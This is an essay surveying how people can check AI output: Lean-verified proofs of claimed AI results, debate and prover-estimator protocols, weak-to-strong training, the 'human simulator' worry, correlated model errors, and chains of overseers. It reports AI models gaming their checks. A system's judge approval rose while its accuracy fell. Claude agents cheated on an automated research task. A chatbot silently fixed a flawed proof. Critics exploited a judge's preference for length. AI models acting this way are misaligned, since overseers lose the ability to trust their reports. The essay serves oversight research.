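A month later the startup Physical Superintelligence used a research system running an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers and had been open since 2008. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports the company's account of the checking. Two independent implementations of Lean accepted the four final theorems, with no gaps or added assumptions. Nobody had formalised the accompanying article, and one of its theorems relied on an unformalised result by other researchers. AI models had also written the formal statements, so a human still had to confirm that these matched what Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured.

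Aaronson announced on his blog in November that the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture had been proved. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, he wrote that he did not fully understand the proof but considered it correct. He cited the Lean check and the specialists who had worked through the argument and explained it. He therefore relied on Lean and on those specialists, but did not have to take the word of the AI model or the company that ran it.

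On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code rather than an ordinary paper, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, and is too long for anyone to read. The next day the non-profit organisation that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof.

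### Who checks the checker?

The traveller's question about the adviser also applies to Lean. Fallible programmers wrote its kernel, which has had bugs. By Löb's theorem, Lean's logic can't prove its own soundness.

A kernel is much easier to examine than the adviser because it does one small job by published rules. Anyone can also write another. Lean (2026) lists the original kernel in C++, others in Rust, and one in Lean itself. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that when OpenAI published its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, people checked it with kernels they had built themselves. Programmers working in different languages are unlikely to make the same mistake, so agreement between kernels is good evidence that the check was done correctly. But all the kernels implement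 the same logic, so if that logic were unsound, they would all accept the same false theorem.

Hardware can also fail. In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions wrong. Repeating the check on other machines can catch such errors. Xataka reports that dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same file, and that an isolated rebuild at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology matched it byte for byte. One of the alternative kernels took 28 minutes to check the file.

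Lean's manual, *The Lean Language Reference*, distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from "malicious" ones, which try to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. Users should therefore treat an AI system as a verifier treats a prover, choosing checks that would work even if it intended to cheat, without assuming that it does.

Lean marks a theorem with two blue ticks once the kernel accepts it. But an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and the ticks still appear if the gap is in an earlier result that the theorem uses. An author can also add an axiom, so the manual advises users to print the list of axioms and check that it contains only Lean's three standard ones. Jason Rute (2025) warned on the Lean community's forum that an AI system could make a bad proof look good by putting inconsistent assumptions before the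 theorem, since anything follows from a contradiction.

For high-risk cases, the manual recommends a program called comparator. The user states the theorem in a file that the prover can't change. Comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation, checks it with the kernel, and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. According to the manual, the user still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator, the isolation, and his own statement of the theorem.

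Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the programs that checked it had unnoticed bugs. That is nearly right, but the logic those programs share could also be flawed, or the formal statement could contain a mistake. A mistake in the statement is usually the more serious danger, because checking the proof with more programs would never reveal it. That danger was small here because the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis fits on one line and was already in Lean's public library of mathematics before Alpöge used it.

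Other formal statements have also been wrong. In the thread *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (August 2026), people who maintain an online encyclopedia of number sequences discussed attempts by language models to settle its open conjectures. One conjecture was about every positive integer, but its formal version covered every natural number, which in Lean includes zero. The model refuted the formal version at zero. The refutation was valid but didn't settle the original conjecture. The system recorded the conjecture as disproved even though the model had pointed out that it was still open.

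A correct theorem can also prove less than was announced. In October OpenAI said it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. After the Lean code came out, a critic argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the theorem established only a weak kind of existence that the official description of the problem excludes. Lean can't settle that dispute, because it is about what the prize problem requires.

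Even when the theorem is right, the Lean proof may differ from the proof people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a bad proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot quietly corrected the factors and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

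Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. For example, OpenAI's paper bounds one quantity using four extra derivatives, while the Lean code needs five and proves the bound in a different way. They say the Lean check is no evidence that the paper's argument is right, but they do not say the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So mathematicians can accept the theorem, but referees still need to check the paper.

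*Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay from Stanford, presents formal proof as a form of scalable oversight, which means methods that let weaker judges supervise more capable AI systems. A person has to check only that one short line of Lean correctly states Fermat's Last Theorem, and can skip the hundreds of pages that prove it. The essay concedes that a wrong statement with a valid proof is "worse than no proof at all". Its argument works best when the statement is short and uses familiar terms, because somebody has to read every new definition the theorem depends on.

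### Where no proof exists

Most of what people ask an adviser cannot be written as a theorem. If she says there is a 70 per cent chance of a bad harvest, one harvest won't show whether 70 per cent was right. If she says the town should spend its money on a school rather than a bridge, somebody could derive her conclusion from axioms about the value of schools and bridges, but people who disagreed with her would reject the axioms.

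Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, rank the ways of checking AI-run research. Formal verifiers come first, followed by running code and physical experiments, with human judgement and an AI model's opinion near the bottom. They cite a chemistry system whose developers found that the language model GPT-4 could not reliably tell its own correct results from flawed ones. Developers had released the code for 83 per cent of the 24 systems examined, but had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38 per cent.

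In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a way to extend checking to such questions. Two AI systems give opposing answers and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which was more truthful and useful. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving and his colleagues hoped that in most debates it would be harder to lie than to refute a lie.

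Suppose the adviser states the total of a ledger with a million entries, and a rival says that she is wrong. The traveller has no time to add it up, so he asks her for the totals of the two halves, which must add up to the figure she gave. If that figure is false, at least one of the half totals is false too, and the rival says which. The adviser then splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. After twenty rounds they reach a single entry, which the traveller can check. If her original total was right, she can give true figures in every round, and the last one will match the entry.

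In the sum-check protocol, the verifier uses random numbers to find a lie, whereas in a debate he relies on the opposing debater to point it out. Debate therefore also works for arguments in ordinary language, which have no algebra to exploit. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can check only small steps can settle any question in PSPACE. If he reads only one side's written argument, he can settle only questions in NP.

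Perfect play is a large assumption. The honest debater must be able to find the flaw, the two debaters must not collude, and training must produce debaters who play this well. The judge must also answer the last small question correctly. He does not need to know in advance which debater is honest. But if both have learned the same falsehood, neither will challenge it, and the debate will end in the wrong answer.

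Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described another difficulty in 2020, the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose the adviser defends a false claim with a hundred-step argument. One step must be false, but she has built the argument so that neither she nor her rival can tell which, just as someone can know a number has factors without being able to find them. The rival has to attack one step, and 99 times in 100 he picks a sound one. The judge sees that the step is sound and decides for the adviser.

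Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The prover breaks her claim into smaller claims, as before. Her opponent, the estimator, gives a probability for each of them instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on the claim she picked until they reach something the judge can decide.

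The estimator is like a bookmaker. The prover can beat him only if she knows something that his odds leave out. In the example, he gives each of the hundred steps a 99 per cent chance of being true. She doesn't know which step is false, so she can't profit by betting on any of them. If the judge treats the steps as independent, the chance that all hundred are true is only 37 per cent, so she has not proved her claim.

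An honest prover can run into the same trouble. If all hundred steps are true but the estimator again gives each a 99 per cent chance, each figure is wrong by only one point, so she gains little by correcting any one of them. Together, though, these errors lower the probability of the conclusion from 100 to 37 per cent. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore assume that true claims have stable arguments, whose conclusions hardly change when the probabilities of the smaller claims change a little. Newman's cable is stable because it survives if one strand is slightly weaker than it seemed, unlike a long chain in which every link must hold. With this assumption, they prove that an honest debater can win using about as much computing as the opponent.

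An ordinary mathematical proof is such a chain, but a kernel can check every link. Arguments about harvests or schools more often draw on many separate considerations, so some of these arguments may be stable, though nobody has shown how many. They also end in small questions that a person has to judge, such as whether to believe a report about last year's rain, or whether a child's schooling matters more than a farmer's shorter journey. If the traveller tends to misjudge such questions in a predictable way, a skilled debater can win by steering the debate towards them.

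## What happens when a weaker overseer relies on a stronger AI system?

An overseer is the person or system that decides whether to accept an AI system's output. An overseer who is less capable than the system is in much the same position as the traveller with the adviser, except that nobody needs to argue about infallibility, because no AI system is infallible. OpenAI's model got a sign wrong in one of its 722 manuscripts, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a 2025 test in which specialised legal AI tools made things up in 17 to 34 per cent of queries. The practical question is when an overseer has good reason to rely on an answer that might be wrong.

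Overseers have four main options, and people in the earlier disputes defended a version of each. Overseers can check every answer, as Cole's audience could. They can check some answers and extrapolate to the rest, as Vātsyāyana did from medicine to heaven. They can ask other models and look for agreement, as Tertullian did with churches. Or they can trust the system until something goes wrong, as Kumārila and Reid recommended.

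### Checking every answer

If an answer can be checked, it doesn't matter how clever the system is, but checking still takes the overseer time. In *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, Gholinejad (2026) models engineers who review AI agents' changes to a program, some of which are based on out-of-date information about the project. Suppose the engineers can read 100 changes a day and notice 80 per cent of the bad ones they read. If the agents make 100 changes a day, 20 per cent of the bad ones get through. If the agents make 1,000, the engineers can read only a tenth of them, so they catch 8 per cent of the bad ones, and 46 times as many get through. The engineers could limit the agents to 100 changes a day, but they would then lose most of the benefit of using them.

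Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this problem to spread through the economy because the cost of doing work is falling faster than the cost of checking it, which gives firms a reason to release unchecked work. They add that people learn to check work by doing routine versions of it as juniors, so a firm that automates the routine work will have fewer good checkers later. These are predictions from an economic model, and nobody has yet measured the size of the effects.

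An overseer can check a long task at intervals, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works out how far apart the checks can be. Suppose each step has a 95 per cent chance of being right if all the earlier ones were. The chance that every step is right is then 51 per cent over thirteen steps and 49 per cent over fourteen, so an overseer who wants at least an even chance of finding no mistake can go at most thirteen steps between checks. A task of 100 steps needs eight checks. If each check repairs 99 per cent of faulty stretches, the chance that any error remains is under 4 per cent. The 99 per cent is only an illustration, though, and a weak overseer may repair far fewer.

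Automatic checks are still rare in AI-run research. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that could run one experiment after another without human help. Only one had an outside check on its results built into the process, and that system predates today's language models.

### Trusting by default

People often believe answers they can't check. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a controlled study in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to think their code was secure.

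Researchers test this kind of trust with a set-up called consultancy, in which an adviser argues for one answer to a question and a weaker judge decides whether to accept it. Experimenters usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors in experiments with human advisers happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

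This is a harsh test, since real AI systems aren't under orders to be wrong half the time. An overseer who always defers to a system that is right 95 times in 100 will be right just as often. But the experiments show that judges were no better at resisting a skilful adviser when she was wrong than when she was right, so feeling convinced gave them no added protection. Default trust is only as good as the system's accuracy and honesty. The system's stated confidence isn't much help either. Liu and colleagues cite a survey of language models which found that ranges the models gave as 99 per cent certain contained the right answer only 65 per cent of the time. Figures like these give an overseer the kind of reason for doubt that Reid and Burge both said should make trust give way.

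### Learning from a weaker teacher

Overseers can also train a system on the cases they can judge and hope it does well on the rest. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a weak model in place of the human overseer and a strong model in place of the future AI system. They had the weak model label a set of examples and trained the strong model on those labels, including the mistakes. They then compared the result with the same strong model trained on correct labels.

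The measure is the share of the performance gap recovered. Suppose the weak model gets 60 per cent of questions right, and the strong model gets 80 per cent after training on correct labels. If the strong model instead gets 75 per cent after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75 per cent of the gap. A score of zero means the strong model does no better than the weak one.

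On standard language tasks, the strong model often did much better than its teacher, and larger students recovered more of the gap, but on chess puzzles larger students recovered less. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the strong model usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap. This was the most worrying result, because judging replies is close to what a human overseer has to do.

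A strong student model can outperform the weaker teacher whose labels it learns from. The usual explanation is that the student has already learned a good deal from its earlier training, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved something like this for a simplified mathematical model. The student improves at first if its earlier training has put it close enough to the right answer, then stops at a limit set by the teacher's bias. More teaching can make the results worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites a large study in which adding more examples labelled by the teacher eventually eliminated the gain.

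One remedy is to filter out the teacher's bad labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether a label was right, and kept only the labels with the highest predicted chance of being right. In one general-knowledge test, the teacher answered 52.6 per cent of questions correctly and the student answered 79.4 per cent correctly before any training. Training on a random sample of the teacher's labels raised the student's score to 86.0 per cent, compared with 87.1 per cent for the filtered labels and 87.0 per cent for correct labels. The method also worked on competition mathematics with a teacher that solved fewer than 5 per cent of the problems.

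The small network needs some correct labels to learn from, but they can come from a different, easier set of questions of the same type. It worked less well when Uzunoğlu and colleagues moved it from one type of task to another, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. Likewise, an authority's record of being right about bridges is weaker evidence that it is right about the next life, which is a different type of question.

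In 2026 Anthropic gave the whole research problem to AI. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first had two people spend seven days adjusting four known methods, the best of which recovered 23 per cent of the gap on a set of chat replies. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97 per cent. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the AI's best method also recovered 94 per cent on mathematics and 47 per cent on coding. The second best recovered 75 per cent on mathematics but made the coding results worse. The researchers saw no clear improvement when they tried one of the methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.

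The 97 per cent figure is less relevant to real oversight than it looks. The agents could submit answers as often as they liked to a server that held the correct ones and returned a score, so they chose among methods using information that an overseer lacks when nobody can check the answers. Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. Another ran the code it was supposed to be judging. The researchers were able to detect and disqualify these entries because they still understood what the agents had done.

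### The human simulator

An AI system that outperforms its overseer on average may still have learned to tell the overseer what he wants to hear. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this worry with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system considers many complicated plans, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out a plan whose predicted picture looks good to people. Some plans would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the picture would look just as good. If the system can predict the picture correctly in those cases, some part of it must be keeping track of the tampering.

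The owners could train an extra part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. But they can only train it on cases simple enough that they know the answer themselves, and Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would do perfectly on those cases. The "direct translator" reports what the system has inferred about the diamond. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. The two agree in the training cases because the person is always right there. If a thief later fools the camera, the translator will answer that the diamond is gone, while the simulator will answer that it is safe.

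The owners can't tell from the answers which reporter they have, however many simple cases they check. If they make any mistakes in the training data, the simulator will even score better than the translator, because it will copy the mistakes. The owners could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to rely on this. A cleverer plan might fool those too, and the owners would have to keep adding cameras to keep up with their own security system.

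Their argument shows that this kind of training can fail, but not how often it would. They thought it plausible that a system would learn to translate, because it has already worked out where the diamond is, and simulating a person would take extra work.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems to which the researchers knew the answers. A weaker Gemini model, which could solve only about two thirds of the problems itself, judged each solution, and the stronger model got a reward whenever the judge accepted its solution. The stronger model improved for a while, but then the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. An overseer who saw only the approval would have thought that training was going well.

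Kenton and colleagues then had the same model also play a critic, which tried to convince the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 without it. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because an overseer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

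The critic could also fool the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favored longer ones. The researchers had to limit each criticism to 150 words, which also stopped the critic from explaining some points properly. They think a model trained through debate will probably learn to exploit its judge unless someone restricts the debaters.

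### Debates in front of weaker judges

Earlier experiments had tested whether debate helps a judge who takes no part in training. In 2024, Khan and colleagues let debaters quote from a story that the judge hadn't read, and found that judges did better with a debate than with one adviser. The same year, Kenton and colleagues tested mathematics, coding and logic problems with nothing hidden from the judge, and found smaller gains. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) write in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the benefit in this earlier work seems to have come from giving the judge evidence, and less from helping the judge reason about it.

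They then looked for the conditions in which debate helps a judge that can already see everything. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. They tried five pairs, each with a stronger debating model and a weaker judge. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting wrong solutions it would otherwise have accepted.

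In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. For instance, a critic might name an input that made the program fail, and the judge would work through it. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion as testimony. Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a critic helps most by pointing to something small enough for the judge to check.

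Debate also helped human judges somewhat. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. They asked about scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as mirror life, and chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Each person picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after the debate, but barely changed with a single adviser, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

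An accuracy of 57.6 per cent is only modestly better than the 50 per cent expected from chance. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when several people cast votes of different weights. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, although that drop could have been chance. When similar AI judges discussed a case, minorities abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

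The weakest judges may need an alternative to debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two advisers work through their disagreement together, step by step, and show the judge the outcome. The weakest judge did 6.3 per cent better with this procedure than with debate, while two stronger judges did about 3 per cent worse. A judge who can't follow experts arguing against each other may still be able to understand how they reach agreement. But with either method, a mistake that both advisers share will go unnoticed.

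### Asking other models

When advisers make the same mistakes, their agreement is little evidence that they are right, and AI models make many of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. If a question has three wrong answers and the models choose among them at random, they should agree a third of the time. Kim and colleagues found that errors were correlated, and more strongly so for models from the same developer and for more accurate models.

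Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models got more capable. Their measure allows for the agreement expected between accurate models simply because both are often right. Harder questions explained only a little of the trend. The finding is awkward for overseers, who have most reason to ask a second model when the first has become too good for them to check.

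Shared errors reduce the benefit of consulting several AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasts and reports an average correlation of 0.77 (0 means the errors are unrelated, 1 that they always move together). It gives the usual range for people as 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters are equally good and their errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error (its typical squared size) by (1 + 2*r*) ÷ 3. The average has less than half the variance of a single forecast when *r* is 0.2, but 85 per cent of it when *r* is 0.77. At 0.77, asking all three models therefore reduces the variance about as much as asking 1.2 independent ones. Some of the correlation may come from events that surprised everyone, and the figure for people comes from other studies, so the real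 difference between models and people could be smaller.

Another bias is that models acting as evaluators recognise their own writing and favour it, as Panickssery and colleagues found in experiments that Ghanem cites. An overseer who asks a model to choose between its own answer and someone else's should allow for this.

Ghanem proposes measuring independence for each pair of models instead of assuming it. Suppose one model writes programs and another reviews them. The reviewer misses 10 per cent of the flaws that testers plant from other sources, but 30 per cent of the flaws that the writer makes. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 3, which means the reviewer tends to miss the kinds of flaws the writer makes. A ratio of 1 would mean that it catches the writer's flaws as well as it catches others. Two models from different companies can have a high ratio because both may have learned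 from the same public code. A person's ratio can also rise if he reads the model's verdict before forming his own.

Ghanem also argues that some checks don't share a model's blind spots. A program that runs code on thousands of odd inputs, or a formal proof, will catch the kinds of flaw it covers, regardless of the model's assessment of the code. In a 2025 contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted security flaws and 18 real ones that nobody had known about.

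### Chains of overseers

If people can't supervise a very capable system directly, they might supervise one slightly more capable than themselves, use that to supervise the next, and so on. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often such a chain would work. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. In one game, a model hides a flaw in a program and the overseer has to find it by reading the code. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about ten games in eleven.

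In their model, every step of the chain has to succeed, so the steps' chances of success are multiplied together. Splitting a large gap into smaller steps makes each step easier but adds more steps that can fail. Whether this helps depends on which side has the advantage when the overseer and the system it oversees are equally capable. The table applies their formula to a system 800 points more capable than its first overseer. In the middle column, the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable system. In the last column, neither side has an advantage.

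| Steps in the chain | Chance of success if overseeing is easier | Chance of success if neither is easier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

A chain of overseers helps up to a point in the middle column and only does harm in the last. Inserting more overseers therefore helps only if overseeing is the easier job.

Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success in each of their four games, using the best number of steps, when the final system is 400 points ahead. It was 9.4 per cent in a simulated escape from a laboratory, 10.0 per cent for the hidden flaws, and 13.5 per cent in the party game Mafia, where players must find a secret killer. In debate it was 51.7 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent a judge would get by guessing. All four figures fall further as the gap grows.

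These estimates come from early 2025 models that pretended to misbehave because they were instructed to. In the escape game, another model narrated the story and decided who won. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about today's systems.

The chain differs from Chillingworth's regress because it has a first member, the human overseer, who can begin work without being certified by anyone else. Its difficulty is that the chance of success shrinks with each step, as in Lewis's calculation, because the model allows no good result after a failed step. Engels and colleagues admit that real steps might not be independent. A later overseer might catch what an earlier one missed, or a system that got past one overseer might corrupt the next.

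They also note that even a good chain has to keep working. If people use it once a year and each use has a 10 per cent risk of an irreversible failure, they have an even chance of losing control within about six and a half years.

### Where human judgement belongs

Li and colleagues argue that human judgement has to remain the final reference. Their argument starts from a monitor that reads only a system's own records. If two runs leave identical records but the system kept to its goal in only one, the monitor must give both the same verdict and will be wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same records doesn't help. They give the example of a paper's reference list, where a reference to an invented article can look exactly like a real one, and nobody can tell which it is without searching the literature. They report that in early 2026 about one biomedical paper in 277 cited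 a work that didn't exist.

This is a sound argument for getting information from outside the record, but a program can search the literature as well as a person can. Li and colleagues accept that, and would let machines do routine checks once people have tested them. They want people to decide what goal the system should serve and when to change it. That is hard to dispute for a system meant to serve human purposes, but it gives overseers less help in deciding whether a particular answer is true.

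Gholinejad thinks people should review the standards instead of trying to read every output. In software, these are the decisions and agreements that a program has to respect, such as which team controls a piece of data. They are far fewer than the changes to the code, and a machine can check every change against them. Gholinejad labels this as opinion and reports no measured benefit. One difficulty is that written guidance can go out of date. In his own survey of 452 popular software projects, about half had a file of guidance for AI agents, and in the typical file that mentioned locations in the project, between 9.5 and 22 per cent of those locations no longer existed. A system can fully comply with an outdated standard, so somebody has to keep the standards up to date.

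Liu and colleagues want people to review the reasoning that models rely on. For example, a model would write out its method for spotting security problems, with its evidence and limits, and an expert would approve or correct it once for everyone. This could save a lot of repeated checking. But they cite evidence that a model's explanation often doesn't match how it actually reached its answer, so an expert might approve an excellent method that the model doesn't use.

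Ghanem holds that AI can check AI without a person reading each result, as long as someone has measured how independent the two systems are and any damage would be limited and reversible. People would still decide what the system is supposed to do, answer for the consequences, and be able to stop it. Catalini, Hui and Wu, by contrast, expect AI checks on AI to create false confidence because the models share blind spots.

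The evidence on shared errors supports their warning against using a second model merely because it comes from another company, but it doesn't rule out Ghanem's approach, which would reject a pair with a high ratio. DARPA's contest suggests that machines can do a lot on their own when there are planted flaws to find and programs that test the repairs.

The approach is weaker for work without such tests. Suppose one model reviews another model's plans for a town's schools. People can't measure whether the reviewer misses flaws unless they already know which plans are flawed. If they can recognise only the obvious flaws, they can measure independence only for those, and even after a good result, they won't know whether both models overlook the same subtle ones.
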